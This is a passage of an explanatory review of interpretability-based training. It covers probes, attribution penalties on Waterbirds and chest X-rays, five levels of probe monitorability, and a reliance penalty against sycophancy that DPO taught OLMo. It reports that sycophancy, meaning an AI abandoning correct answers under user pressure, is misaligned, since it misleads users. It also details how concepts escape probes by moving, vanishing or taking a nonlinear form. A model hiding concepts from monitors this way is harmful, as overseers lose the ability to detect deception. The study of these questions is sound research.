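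1. For each token in a collection of Wikipedia articles, record the model's loss, the probability it gave its top choice, and the length of its activation vector at some layer.
2. Fit a formula that predicts the loss from the other two numbers, and label each token by whether the real loss is higher than predicted.
3. Train a linear probe on that layer's activations to predict the labels.
4. Compute the rank correlation between the probe's score and the loss, after removing whatever the probability and the length can explain.

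The last step, the correction, lowered the correlation in GPT-2 small from 0.514 to 0.289. Across 14 models, it removed 60% of the correlation on average, so more than half of the information the probe appeared to extract from the internals was already available from outside. A stricter version also removes whatever a small network can predict from the model's final layer.

Pythia is a family of models made for comparisons of this kind. Its eight sizes share the same training text, tokenizer and type of schedule. At the end of training, they gave these results:

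| Weights | Layers | Attention heads per layer | Correlation | Stricter version |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70M | 6 | 8 | 0.301 | 0.147 |
| 160M | 12 | 12 | 0.382 | 0.169 |
| 410M | 24 | 16 | 0.105 | 0.043 |
| 1B | 16 | 8 | 0.246 | 0.120 |
| 1.4B | 24 | 16 | 0.106 | 0.003 |
| 2.8B | 32 | 32 | 0.208 | 0.088 |
| 6.9B | 32 | 32 | 0.240 | 0.110 |
| 12B | 36 | 40 | 0.238 | 0.097 |

Carmichael treats scores up to 0.15 as too weak to count. Only the two models with 24 layers and 16 heads fall below that, and a second 1.4B model, trained on the text with duplicates removed, scored 0.100. More flexible probes did not recover the signal.

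He then measured ten checkpoints of the 1B and 1.4B models, which have activation vectors of the same length. At step 256 of 143,000, the signal was present in both, at 0.315 and 0.297. Around step 16,000, it fell below 0.15 in both. In the 1B model it had recovered by step 32,000 and finished at 0.246. In the 1.4B model it recovered only briefly, around step 64,000, and finished at 0.106. Both models kept getting better at predicting text throughout. The 1.4B model finished with the lower perplexity, a measure of prediction error, at 18.4 versus 20.6, so the loss of the signal was not visible in its outputs.

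The title claims more than the data can support. No other Pythia size has either 24 layers or 16 heads, so one can't tell whether the layers, the heads or something else about these runs matters. Carmichael calculates a probability of 0.036 that the two models sharing this design would have the lowest scores by chance. But the 2.8B and 6.9B models also share a design, and if either pair would have counted, the probability doubles to about 0.07. The training recipe matters too, since Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B have the same number of layers and heads and the same vector length, but score 0.313 and 0.093. The H-neuron classifiers also did worst on Llama 3.1 8B, but this may be a coincidence, since they use different information.

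The signal has limited practical use even where it survives. In GPT-2 small, when the probe and a confidence check each flagged 10% of the tokens, 10.8% of all errors were flagged only by the probe, compared with the 8.1% that random flagging would have given in its place. The probe was close to chance on fluent falsehoods in all three models Carmichael tried.

Carmichael trained a new probe at every checkpoint, which is the most important detail for anyone monitoring a training run. He could do this because the text contains the right answer for every token. A supervisor watching for deception has no such labels. If an old probe's reading falls to zero, that alone doesn't show whether the model has stopped representing deception or now represents it in a way the probe can't detect.

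## Training an image classifier not to rely on the background

Carmichael's signal faded even though nobody was training against it. A reliance penalty adds an attribution score to the training loss, so training directly pushes that score down. Olah and colleagues suggested something similar in 2018 but didn't try it. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) had already tried it with attributions to a model's inputs.

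### Penalties on pixels

The motivating case was a model for deciding which pneumonia patients need care first. Asthma raises these patients' risk, but the model had learned that it lowers the risk, because hospitals had given asthma patients better care and their outcomes in the data were therefore better. A model with such a rule scores well on any test data with the same pattern, so its accuracy doesn't reveal the problem.

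In the method of Ross and colleagues, a person marks the inputs that should not matter, and training penalises the model's sensitivity to them:

loss = classification error + λ × Σ (∂F/∂xᵢ)², summed over the marked inputs i

F is the sum of the model's log probabilities for all the classes. The researchers chose to shrink the slopes of the wrong inputs rather than enlarge those of the right inputs, because a confident model often has small slopes everywhere and nobody knows in advance how large the slopes of the right inputs should be.

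The researchers tested the penalty on handwritten digits. A small network normally got 96% of the test images right. The researchers then added a grey square to one corner of every image. In the training images, the shade of the square indicated the digit, and in the test images it was random. Training accuracy rose to 99.6%, but test accuracy fell to 55%. When the researchers marked the squares and added the penalty, test accuracy returned to its normal level.

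Developers usually choose the λ that does best on held-out data, but if that data contains the same shortcut, this method will favour a model that uses it. Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the penalty is about as large as the classification error. In their tests, being off by a factor of ten made little difference, but with a far larger λ the model did no better than guessing.

They also tried a version without marks. It trains a model, then trains another with a penalty for relying on the inputs where the first model's slopes were steepest, and repeats. This lets an expert choose among models that use different evidence. On the digits, the second model recovered normal accuracy, but some later ones used the squares again.

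Marking pixels is practical when a shortcut is always in the corners of the image. It is much harder when the shortcut is water, which can be anywhere in a photograph and have almost any colour. However, marked pixels stay in the same place throughout training, while the network can start using different neurons to represent a concept as its weights change.

### A penalty on a concept direction

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) apply the penalty to activations inside the network. The paper comes from Goodfire, a company with a commercial interest in the result. Goodfire says it was "founded to advance and apply" interpretability, and according to the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, it has "blue chip customers" and a valuation of $1.25 billion.

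The paper uses two kinds of training rule. Expression rules limit how much of a concept appears in the model's outputs or activations, and reliance rules limit how much the concept affects the model's decision. For example, a model that screens job applications may represent an applicant's gender, but its score should not depend on it. Conversely, a model may need to rely on a concept that its outputs should not express, since it has to recognise a harmful request in order to refuse it. The vision experiments all concern reliance. Fel and colleagues also apply reliance penalties to sycophancy in language models and use probe readings as rewards.

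The penalty needs a concept direction, which is a vector v with one weight for every neuron in a layer. A concept direction is therefore a weighted neuron group. Fel and colleagues mostly compute it as a difference of means:

v = (average activations with the concept − average activations without it), divided by its length

Suppose a layer has two neurons, and their average activations are (5, 6) over water and (2, 2) over land. The difference is (3, 4), which has length 5, so v = (0.6, 0.8).

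The training objective is

loss = task loss + λ × average of (attribution to v)²

and one of the attributions that the researchers use is activation times gradient, taken along v:

attribution to v = (g · v) × (z · v)

Here z is the layer's activation vector for one image and g is the gradient of the output score with respect to z. If z = (2, 1) and g = (1, 0.5), then z · v = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2 and g · v = 0.6 + 0.4 = 1. The attribution is 2 and its square is 4, so with λ = 0.1 this image adds 0.4 to the loss.

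Training can remove this penalty in two ways. It can change the later layers until g = (1, −0.75), which makes g · v = 0.6 − 0.6 = 0. The output still depends on both neurons, but when the background changes from land to water, their effects on the output cancel. Or it can change the earlier layers until z = (2, −1.5), which makes z · v = 0. The later layers are then as sensitive to the concept as before, but the activations no longer vary with it in that direction. The developer wanted the first change, but either one reduces the penalty to zero.

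Because the attribution contains a slope, training on it requires the slope of a slope. Standard software computes this with a second backward pass.

The researchers compared seven attributions:

| Penalty | What it squares |
|---|---|
| Gradient | g · v |
| SmoothGrad | g · v, averaged over noisy copies of the activations |
| Gradient × input | (g · v) × (z · v) |
| Integrated Gradients | z · v times the average slope as the concept's part of z grows from zero to its actual size |
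| Deletion | the change in output when the concept's part of z is zero |
| Noise | the change in output after adding a random amount of v |
| Shuffle | the change in output when another image's value replaces z · v |

Integrated Gradients and deletion give the same entries, apart from numerical error, because only one coordinate changes, as with the knowledge neurons in BERT.

Fel and colleagues prove that the choice of penalty doesn't matter in the simplest case, where the activations are fixed and the output is a weighted sum w · z plus a constant. Every penalty is then a multiple of (w · v)², so each one is zero exactly when the output doesn't depend on the concept. If some solution fits the task equally well without the concept, all seven penalties lead to the same solutions.

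The researchers also point out that penalising the slope of the loss would be a mistake, because that slope vanishes once a model fits its training data exactly, even if the model uses only the background. They say the method of Ross and colleagues has this flaw, but the formula in the 2017 paper avoids it by using the sum of the log probabilities of all classes. With two classes and a probability of 0.99 for the right one, the slope with respect to the difference in logits is 0.01 for the loss and 0.98 for this sum (ignoring signs).

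### Waterbirds

Waterbirds is a standard benchmark for classifying birds as landbirds or waterbirds. In its training images, most landbirds appear over land and most waterbirds over water. Fel and colleagues built a stricter version with 2,066 training birds, each shown against the matching background. A model could get every training label right using only the background, so training on the labels does not favor using the bird instead.

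The test images show 256 other birds, each over both backgrounds. The images fall into four groups, such as waterbirds over land, and the main score is the accuracy in the worst group. The researchers started from DINOv2, a pretrained image model that summarises each image in 384 numbers, and added a small network to classify the image from those numbers. In the main experiment, they trained all the weights.

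They computed the background direction from 128 images of 64 birds, each shown over both backgrounds, and recomputed it every 100 training steps. Without a penalty, the worst-group accuracy was 51.6%. With the penalties on the final summary, it ranged from 93% to 97.7% across the seven attributions, averaged over three runs.

The 128 paired images help explain the result because they show the same bird over land and over water, which no training images do. They have no bird labels, but they specify exactly what the classifier should ignore. The experiment therefore shows that a penalty can enforce a rule that a developer already knows how to illustrate, but not that attribution can discover the shortcut.

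Methods that erase the background are a fairer comparison for the penalties than training without a penalty, since they also use information about the background. The simplest, projection, subtracts the part of the activations that lies along v. Two more complex methods, LEACE and INLP, aim to remove everything a linear probe could use to predict the background. With DINOv2 frozen and only the classifier trained, erasure worked about as well as the penalties, which all scored above 94%. With every weight trainable and the intervention at block 9, an intermediate layer, the penalties did better than erasure, scoring from 85.9% (gradient × input) to 93.8% (shuffle).

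Accuracy also depends on how the developer computes the direction. In a comparison with DINOv2 frozen, worst-group accuracy was about 90% when the penalty used the difference of means and about 80% when it used the direction of a logistic probe. A probe is trained to find the direction that best detects the concept, which may not be the direction in which the activations move when the concept changes.

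For example, suppose water raises h₁ by 1 and doesn't affect h₂, but changes in lighting move both neurons equally. The best probe for water is h₁ − h₂, because the subtraction cancels the lighting. If the network's output is h₁ + h₂, its slope along the probe's direction (1, −1) is zero, so a penalty on that slope is also zero, even though water raises the output by 1. The difference of means between images with and without water is (1, 0), and the output's slope along it is 1. A developer who has an accurate probe may therefore still need a different vector for training.

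The same procedure can enforce conditional rules. Fel and colleagues trained classifiers on frozen activations from DINOv3, a newer image model, and applied the penalty only to images in which a chosen SAE feature was active. One rule was to recognise golf balls by a watermark if the image had one, and otherwise by the ball. On images with a watermark, masking the watermark lowered the golf-ball logit by about 33%, and masking the ball by about 6%. Because masking changes the image itself, this test doesn't depend on the attributions used in training. The rule is a bad one for most purposes, so the method can enforce harmful rules as well as useful ones.

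### Chest X-rays

Doctors often treat a pneumothorax, or collapsed lung, with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. A classifier can therefore learn to detect the drain instead of the collapsed lung. It would then be least useful for patients who have not been treated yet.

Fel and colleagues trained a linear classifier on the activations of RAD-DINO, a pretrained model for X-rays whose weights they left unchanged. Half of the 1,152 training X-rays showed both a pneumothorax and a drain, and the other half showed neither. Without a penalty, the classifier's worst-group accuracy was 33.3%. The same classifier trained on balanced data reached 56.0%.

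In this experiment, a language model chose what to penalise:

1. Train an SAE on RAD-DINO's activations and keep the 120 features that best separate the training images with a pneumothorax from those without.
2. For each feature, show Claude Opus 5.5 the five X-rays that activate it most, with the active regions highlighted, and ask how likely it is to be a misleading cue.
3. Keep the features that score at least 8 out of 10, and use their activations to sort X-rays into those that seem to contain misleading cues and those that don't.
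4. Compute the difference of means between the two sets. If one direction is not enough, add the main directions in which matched pairs of images differ.

The researchers tried two prompts. The first told Claude that drains were the problem, and 24 features passed. The second asked only for cues that are not evidence of a pneumothorax, and 38 features passed, including ones for drains, electrodes and text printed on the image. With either prompt, penalising several directions at once gave the best results, and some penalties matched or exceeded the 56.0% from balanced data.

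The test set is too small to support a claim that the method beats balanced data. It has 100 patients, 25 in each group, so one patient changes a group's accuracy by four percentage points, and a group accuracy of 56% has a standard error of about ten points. Guessing would get about half of the cases right in every group, so even the balanced model is close to chance on its worst group. The penalty recovered most or all of the accuracy lost to the shortcut, but the classifier was still poor.

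The procedure was also less autonomous than the description suggests. Nobody told the second version of Claude about drains, but the researchers computed the directions from X-rays in a set of 600 that they had balanced using drain labels. They also chose the number of directions and the strength of the penalty by worst-group accuracy on 100 validation patients, which requires drain labels too. A developer who didn't know about the drains could not have done either. A better test would be to give the procedure an unbalanced set of X-rays and choose the settings without group labels, perhaps with the rule of thumb from Ross and colleagues.

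Goodfire has published its code, but there appears to be no independent replication of either the Waterbirds or the X-ray results yet.

### Five levels of monitoring

Before the paper appeared, *Goodfire and Training on Interpretability*, a post on the forum LessWrong, had criticised the company's plans to use interpretability in training. It argued that optimising against an interpretability technique eventually degrades the technique. Fel and colleagues accept that this can happen. They respond that "monitorable" is too vague a word, because a concept that one probe can no longer read may be easy for another to find. They therefore define five levels, each of which allows more of the original monitor to change:

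| Level | Monitor |
|---|---|
| 1 | The original probe, unchanged |
| 2 | A new linear probe on the same layer |
| 3 | A new nonlinear probe on the same layer |
| 4 | A new probe on a different layer |
| 5 | A different model that reads the inputs or outputs |

Success at level 5 doesn't show that the concept is readable anywhere in the trained model, since the other model may recognise it from the input alone. Levels 2 to 4 require labelled examples for each new probe, which are easy to make for backgrounds but not for deception.

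On Waterbirds, the original probe was the direction computed before the penalised training began. The table gives its AUROC afterwards (0.5 is guessing):

| Training | Worst-group accuracy | Original probe |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 frozen, any penalty | above 94% | unchanged |
| All weights trainable, penalty at block 9 | 85.9% to 93.8% | 0.98 to 1.0 |
| All weights trainable, penalty on the final summary | 93% to 97.7% | near 1.0 for gradient, SmoothGrad and noise; close to 0.5 for the most accurate penalties |

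With DINOv2 frozen, the activations cannot change, so a probe that reads them will keep working. The same is true of the X-ray experiment, so it provides no evidence about monitorability under pressure. The results at block 9 are the most encouraging, because the probe still worked there even though the activations could have changed. On the final summary, the penalties that improved accuracy most also made the old probe useless.

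A failed probe has at least three possible explanations, and they have very different consequences for a supervisor.

### The background moves to a new direction

The encoder (the part of the network before the penalised layer) can represent the background along a different direction, which the old probe doesn't detect and the penalty doesn't cover. Fel and colleagues observed this on Waterbirds when they kept the penalised direction fixed throughout training. Worst-group accuracy rose, so the penalty had some effect. But the difference of means between water and land moved steadily away from its starting point, whereas it hardly moved without a penalty.

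They explain the movement with a small linear model. Suppose h₁ carries the background, h₂ carries the bird's shape, and the output is w₁h₁ + w₂h₂. An extreme form of the penalty removes h₁ from the output altogether. The predictions are now wrong by an amount that depends on the background, and training can reduce this error by mixing some of the background into h₂, which the output already uses. If the background used to contribute β times its value to the output, then at the first step

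change in the background's weight in h₂ = learning rate × w₂ × β

With a learning rate of 0.1, w₂ = 1 and β = 2, the weight goes from 0 to 0.2. The update doesn't depend on how much background is already in h₂, so the weight starts growing immediately, even if the removal was perfect. The growth slows as the error shrinks. The old representation in h₁ receives no gradient, so it doesn't change.

If training continues, this model returns to its original dependence on the background. Stopping early can help if the unwanted feature is strongly correlated with legitimate ones. In that case, training quickly recovers most of the lost accuracy while restoring only about half of the original reliance, and the other half returns slowly. If the features are uncorrelated, stopping early doesn't help.

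A new linear probe finds the background after such a move, so monitoring at level 2 is enough. For training, the remedy is to recompute the direction regularly. The researchers tested this with the gradient × input penalty over ten runs. When they recomputed the direction every 50 steps, worst-group accuracy rose from about 85% to about 95% after the first update and stayed there. When they waited 500 or 5,000 steps, the attribution to the background increased again between updates, and accuracy dropped temporarily after each update.

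The right interval depends on how fast the network relearns the background, which depends on the learning rate and how much the background would still help with the task. Each update removes the new representation of the background, which increases the error again and pushes the network to relearn it. On Waterbirds this cycle ended, presumably because the bird alone is enough to predict every label. If a concept provided information available nowhere else, using it would still reduce the error, so training would keep pushing the network to relearn it.

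### The background disappears

Training can also lower the penalty by removing the background from the layer's activations, as in the worked example when the activations changed until z · v was zero. This works only for attributions that contain z · v, such as gradient × input, Integrated Gradients and deletion.

Fel and colleagues tracked the average activations of the four groups of images in the final summary of the fully trainable model. Under the gradient penalty, the averages moved but stayed apart. Under gradient × input with a regularly updated direction, the averages for waterbirds over land and waterbirds over water converged, as did those for the two groups of landbirds. A new nonlinear probe also failed to detect the background. The probe was more powerful than the classifier that reads the same layer, so the classifier probably could not use the background either.

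The researchers count this as circumvention because the old probe stops working. But the model classifies birds without using the background, as the developer asked, so this isn't circumvention in the sense that the model still uses or retains the concept. Whether losing a concept matters depends on the concept. A bird classifier doesn't need to represent lakes, but a language model that could no longer recognise harmful requests would be unable to refuse them, and a supervisor could no longer use its activations to detect them.

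A simple way to prevent the erasure is to treat z · v as a constant when computing the gradient of the penalty. Training can then lower the penalty only by changing the later layers, not by shrinking z · v. Fel and colleagues tested intermediate settings by passing only a fraction of the gradient through z · v. For small fractions, the original probe worked as well as it did without a penalty. Above a certain fraction it failed abruptly, and a larger λ made it fail at a smaller fraction. A small change in a training setting can therefore determine whether a concept remains readable, and worst-group accuracy alone would not reveal the difference.

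### The background survives in a nonlinear form

The most troublesome case for a supervisor is when linear probes can't detect a concept that the model can still use. This happened on Waterbirds after applying LEACE at block 9. The original probe's AUROC fell to 0.44 and a new linear probe reached only 0.59, but a nonlinear probe stayed above 0.98. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the concept again.

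Two neurons are enough to show how this is possible. Suppose the first is 1 or −1 depending on the shape of the bird's beak, and the second has the same value as the first over water and the opposite value over land:

| Beak | Background | h₁ | h₂ | h₁ × h₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long | Water | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Short | Water | −1 | −1 | 1 |
| Long | Land | 1 | −1 | −1 |
| Short | Land | −1 | 1 | −1 |

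The average activations are (0, 0) for both backgrounds, so no linear probe can separate them. But the product of the two activations identifies the background exactly. The next layer can recover the background with ReLUs, because |h₁ + h₂| − |h₁ − h₂| is 2 over water and −2 over land, and an absolute value is the sum of two ReLUs. Similarly, LEACE equalised the averages but left a difference in how the activations vary together.

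The paper's summary of the vision experiments lists hiding from the original probe as one of three ways a concept can escape the penalty. In the Waterbirds results, however, this resulted from erasure rather than a reliance penalty. Projection and INLP also made the original probe fail at block 9 while a nonlinear probe still worked, but the original probe kept working under all the attribution penalties at that layer. Erasure blocks the concept completely at one point, whether or not the later layers would have used it. A reliance penalty can be satisfied without removing anything, so it may well put less pressure on the network to hide information.

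Fel and colleagues studied the process in a small artificial network that had to predict a label from several legitimate features and one unwanted feature. They projected out the unwanted feature and recomputed the projection at different intervals. The best possible accuracy was about 0.81 with the unwanted feature and 0.65 without it.

| | Recomputed every 20 steps or more | Recomputed every 10 steps or fewer |
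|---|---|---|
| Linear probe (share of variation explained) | 0.90 to 0.93 | at most 0.014 |
| Accuracy just after a new projection | about 0.50 | 0.80 |

With longer intervals, the network had time to rebuild a linear representation, which a linear probe could find. Removing this representation also damaged the legitimate features it overlapped with, so accuracy fell to chance. Shortening the intervals stopped the network from rebuilding a linear representation, but it learned a nonlinear code instead, which is harder to detect. The linear probe found almost nothing, while a nonlinear probe explained 99% of the variation, and the network was nearly as accurate as it was without intervention.

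These figures come from a single run, and the boundary between the two outcomes is uncertain. In a similar experiment with five runs, recomputing the direction every 20 steps led to the nonlinear code, not the linear one. The network took several hundred steps to learn the code because the layers that write it and the layers that read it had to develop together. When the researchers removed the nonlinear layer above the projection, the network could not use the code and its accuracy fell to chance. So recomputing the direction more often is not always safer, at least when the intervention removes the concept completely. A short test run may also end before the problem appears.

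The three explanations lead to different patterns of probe results:

| What happened to the background | Original probe | New linear probe | New nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stayed, but the output ignores it | works | works | works |
| Moved to a new direction | fails | works | works |
| Disappeared from the layer | fails | fails | fails |
| Survived in a nonlinear form | fails | fails | works |

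The last two rows differ only in the nonlinear probe, which can fail because it is too simple or has too few examples. Fel and colleagues acknowledge that a network might combine the concept with several other features at once or spread it over several layers, either of which would require a different monitor. Probing a later layer is a useful second check, since the later layers must decode the concept before a linear output can use it.

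Probes also cannot show whether the output depends on what they find. To test that, the researchers recommend erasing the concept afresh and comparing the model's accuracy with the best accuracy possible without the concept. In the artificial network, accuracy was 0.80 and the best possible without the concept was 0.65, which showed that the network was still using the unwanted feature. The researchers could calculate the 0.65 because they had designed the data. For a real task, a developer would have to estimate this figure from examples in which the shortcut doesn't work, and anyone with enough of those examples could test the model on them directly.

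## Training a language model without increasing sycophancy

Sycophancy in language models can be much harder to trace to the training data than the Waterbirds and chest X-ray shortcuts, which anyone could have spotted by looking through the images. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (Blank, Ying and colleagues, 2026) found that the language model OLMo 3 became far more sycophantic during a training stage whose data looks harmless. Fel and colleagues then tried to prevent this with a reliance penalty, without changing the data. Both groups could rerun the stage because Ai2, which develops OLMo, publishes the data and the intermediate checkpoints.

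### Direct preference optimisation

The stage uses direct preference optimisation (DPO). Its data consists of prompts with two replies each, one marked as chosen and one as rejected. Training raises the probability of the chosen reply relative to the rejected one, measured against a frozen copy of the model from before the stage:

reward of a reply = β × ln(its probability now / its probability before)

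margin = reward of chosen reply − reward of rejected reply

loss = −ln σ(margin)

Here β is a constant. If β is 1 and training doubles the probability of the chosen reply and halves the probability of the rejected one, the margin is ln 2 + ln 2 ≈ 1.39, and the loss falls from 0.69 to 0.22. The loss depends only on the margin, so a mediocre reply can be useful as the chosen one if the rejected one is worse.

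### Counting changed answers

To measure sycophancy, Blank and colleagues asked each model multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a standard test of knowledge, and then objected to its answer. They used 1,000 questions that every model in the study had answered correctly at first, and 11 objections, from "Are you sure?" to "That's wrong! Correct yourself immediately." The sycophancy rate is the share of conversations in which the model switched to a wrong answer.

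For the version of OLMo 3 with seven billion weights, the rate rose from 12% to 32% during DPO. It stayed about the same through the final stage, reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers.

These percentages depend heavily on which objections are used. When the researchers added objections that named a particular wrong answer, every model gave in more often. Fel and colleagues used 17 objections to collect 4,706 conversations from the model before DPO, and it gave in 47% of the time. Rates from the two papers are therefore not comparable. The measure also counts only correct answers that the model abandons, so a model that never changed its answer would score perfectly despite never correcting a real mistake that a user pointed out.

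### Learning the difference between two models

In nearly half of the 260,000 preference pairs, Qwen3-32B wrote the chosen reply and Qwen3-0.6B, a model about one-fiftieth of its size, wrote the rejected one. *Olmo 3* (2025), the developers' report, explains that the value of such data depends mainly on the gap in quality between the two replies, not on the quality of either. But Qwen3-32B was also 22.5 times as sycophantic as Qwen3-0.6B on the test above, and Blank and colleagues propose that OLMo learned this difference along with the differences in quality.

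Their best evidence comes from swapping the labels. Training only on these pairs gave a sycophancy rate of 35%. When the small model's replies were marked as chosen instead, the rate was 0.6%, compared with 12% before DPO. They also trained OLMo on replies from 15 pairs of models. The logarithm of the ratio between the two models' sycophancy rates accounted for 76% of the variation in OLMo's rate after training.

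Imitation of the chosen replies can't explain most of the effect. Training OLMo on the chosen replies without the rejected ones raised sycophancy by less than half as much as DPO did. Six other training methods that use contrasting replies raised it at least as much as DPO.

However, the experiments don't fully separate sycophancy from ability. Larger models in the study were often both more capable and more sycophantic, so two models that differed greatly in one usually differed greatly in the other. A pair that differed in ability but were equally sycophantic would make a better test.

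### A signal too weak to see in any one pair

Only 4% of the data is conversations with more than one turn, and the user corrects a fact in only 11 of these conversations. The model doesn't abandon a correct answer in any of the 11. Blank and colleagues also had a language model judge whether replies endorsed the user's stance. About 6% did, with a slightly lower share among the chosen replies than among the rejected ones. Fel and colleagues asked a judge more narrowly whether replies were sycophantic. It flagged less than 1% of the data, and again flagged more rejected replies than chosen ones.

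Such data can still teach a habit, as an invented example shows. Suppose the chosen reply scores 0.1 higher than the rejected one, on average, on some sign of agreeableness, and the difference is normally distributed across pairs with a standard deviation of 1. The rejected reply then scores higher in 46% of pairs, so inspecting single pairs reveals almost nothing. But over 125,000 pairs, the standard error of the average is only 0.003, so the difference of 0.1 is easy to detect. Training combines small updates from all the pairs, so it can pick up a difference that no reader would notice.

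This would also explain why removing the worst examples doesn't help. *In-the-Wild Model Organisms* (Xiao and Aranguri, 2026) introduced a filter that compares the change in activations between a pair's rejected and chosen replies with the change in activations that DPO produced in the model's behaviour. Removing the 30,000 pairs where the two changes were most similar reduced a different fault by 63%. Blank and colleagues removed up to 60,000 pairs this way without reducing sycophancy. They also found that about 75,000 randomly chosen pairs from the two Qwen models were enough to produce the full increase, so a filter would have to discard most of the data.

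### Penalising the preference margin

The reliance penalty doesn't need to find the responsible pairs. It has the same general form as for images, but the output whose attribution it squares is now the preference margin:

loss = DPO loss + λ × average of [(slope of the margin along v) × (activation along v)]²

The direction v is the difference between the mean activation on replies that give in to an objection and the mean activation on replies that stand firm. Training can still widen the margin by favouring clearer or more accurate replies, but it incurs a penalty for widening the margin through v.

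Fel and colleagues compared several versions of v and chose one computed from pairs of replies to the same objection, such as "You're right, I apologize for the mistake" and "I disagree; I'm confident in my previous response", each followed by an answer. They computed it from the model before DPO, so they didn't have to train a sycophantic model first. Steering along v could bring the share of changed answers anywhere from 0% to 90%, while steering along a random direction reduced it only to 43%. This is good evidence that v affects the behaviour.

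### Comparison with other remedies

The goal was to keep the model's sycophancy at its level before DPO while matching the DPO-trained model's capabilities on six benchmarks of reasoning, mathematics and other skills.

| Method | How it works | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Data filtering | leaves out pairs that score highest on the direction | sycophancy falls only along with DPO's gains |
| Reward shaping | adjusts the training signal for individual replies | the same |
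| Inoculation prompting | asks for the unwanted behaviour in the training prompts, then drops the request | the same |
| Lower learning rate | makes every update smaller | the same |
| Shuffle and noise penalties | penalise the change in margin when the activation along v changes | similar to the methods above |
| Steering during training | adds v to the activations during training only | moderate success |
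| Gradient × input penalty | penalises slope times activation along v | close to the target |

The lower learning rate is a useful control because any method that makes DPO less effective will also make the model less sycophantic. A fall in sycophancy is therefore weak evidence that a method works unless the benchmark gains remain. They did remain with gradient × input, and the researchers could adjust λ to trade benchmark gains against reductions in sycophancy.

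Steering during training is the penalty's closest competitor. The Decoder's *Persona vectors allow Anthropic to steer language model behaviors* reports that Anthropic compares it to a vaccine. Developers add the unwanted direction during training, which puts less pressure on the weights to produce it, and stop adding it afterwards. Steering needs the same direction v as the penalty, so the two most successful methods both relied on reading the model's internals.

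Fel and colleagues repeated the experiment on OLMo 2 with 13 billion weights and OLMo 3 with 32 billion. The penalty again kept sycophancy near its earlier level while preserving the benchmark gains, and values of λ between 0.1 and 1 were enough. The 32B result is the least certain because DPO had made that model only slightly more sycophantic, leaving less for the penalty to prevent. Booth writes in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* that the tested models are roughly 1/300th the size of frontier systems. Fel told him that he expects larger models to have cleaner internal representations.

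### Why only one of the penalties worked

Fel and colleagues suspect that the unsuccessful methods need some sign of sycophancy in the data, which has hardly any. They think gradient × input and steering change the direction of the training updates so strongly that the model learns only in non-sycophantic directions. They haven't tested this explanation directly.

This explanation is plausible for the shuffle penalty, which replaces the activation along v with its value from another example. Suppose the two values are 5 and 5.2, because neither reply is noticeably sycophantic, and the slope is 0.1. The margin changes by 0.02, so the squared penalty is 0.0004, while the gradient × input penalty is (0.1 × 5)² = 0.25. But a much larger λ could make up for the difference, at least in a simple linear model. The noise penalty's failure is harder to explain this way, since the developer chooses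 how much noise to add. So the failures may be partly due to the choice of λ and the amount of noise.

In another experiment, the researchers copied blocks of weights from the penalised 7B model into the ordinary DPO model. Copying five consecutive layers that ended at or just after the penalised layer reproduced up to 76% of the reduction in sycophancy, and kept the benchmark average within 0.6 points of the ordinary DPO model's. Copying single layers from after the penalised one had no effect. These results suggest that the successful penalty did not work quite as its name implies.

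If the later layers had learned to ignore sycophancy, copying them should have helped. Training seems to have mostly changed what the earlier layers write into the residual stream. Gradient × input allows this, as it did on Waterbirds, because shrinking the activation also lowers the penalty. The trained model is still less sycophantic, but this may be as much because it expresses the concept more weakly as because it relies on it less.

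### Whether sycophancy remains readable

To check monitorability, Fel and colleagues followed one 7B training run in which they recomputed v every ten steps. The AUROC of the original direction fell from 0.981 to 0.931, which means that its chance of ranking a firm reply as more sycophantic than one that gave in rose from about 2% to about 7%. Throughout the run, a newly trained linear probe perfectly separated firm replies from those that gave in. This result falls between levels 1 and 2 on the previous section's scale of monitoring levels. Early in training, the direction had moved somewhat, and then it settled.

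The perfect score shows that the model still distinguishes an apology from a refusal to back down, which it must do to understand English, but not that a probe could detect the model giving in to a user in less obvious ways. The researchers wrote the test replies from ten templates, five that give in (such as "I stand corrected") and five that stand firm, and they trained the new probe on replies from the same ten. They hid the answer letter from the probe, but the wording before it was enough to tell the two kinds of reply apart, so a program that searched for the ten phrases would also have scored perfectly.

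The 0.931 is more informative because the original direction came from the model's own conversations, not from the templates. But the researchers tracked only the penalised run, so DPO itself could have caused some of the decline.

### What the developer had to know first

Blank and colleagues found the sycophancy in the model's answers, not its activations, by asking questions, objecting to the answers and counting the results. They had no reason to build v until then, and they needed examples of sycophancy to build it. Reading the activations was useful afterwards, because it let training act on a behaviour that no one could locate in the data.

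A developer might also have avoided the problem without looking inside any model. Blank and colleagues suggest taking the chosen and rejected replies from models with similar sycophancy rates, for example by having a judge pick the better reply from a large pool of models. Tülu 3, another open model, was trained on judged pairs, and its sycophancy fell slightly during DPO. When Blank and colleagues replaced those pairs with replies from the two Qwen models, sycophancy more than doubled. But a large gap in ability makes the pairs useful, and models that are far apart in ability often differ in sycophancy too. Fel and colleagues did not test this remedy, so it isn't clear how much more capability the penalty preserves than choosing the models more carefully would.

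Qwen3-32B presumably differs from Qwen3-0.6B in many other behaviours, and DPO could pass those on in the same way. A penalty on v covers only sycophancy, so each further behaviour would need its own test, examples and direction. Goodfire says it can predict from a preference dataset which behaviours DPO will strengthen, with an R² of 0.9 against what the model learns. If that holds for signals as faint as this one, developers could learn before training which directions to build. However, Fel and colleagues, who also work at Goodfire, say that methods that work through the data have had little success with sycophancy.

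## Using a probe's reading as a reward or penalty

The sycophancy penalty was meant to limit reliance. Most experiments on training against internal readings penalise a probe's score instead, so they limit expression.

Probes are popular partly because they can score every token of a reply with little more computation than running the model takes. An attribution needs a single output number to explain, such as a logit or a preference margin, and a reply of several hundred words has no obvious one. Limiting what a model writes is also often the right goal, as when a developer wants it to stop inventing facts or explaining how to commit a crime. A probe may recognise such text with little computation.

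### Two ways to lower a score

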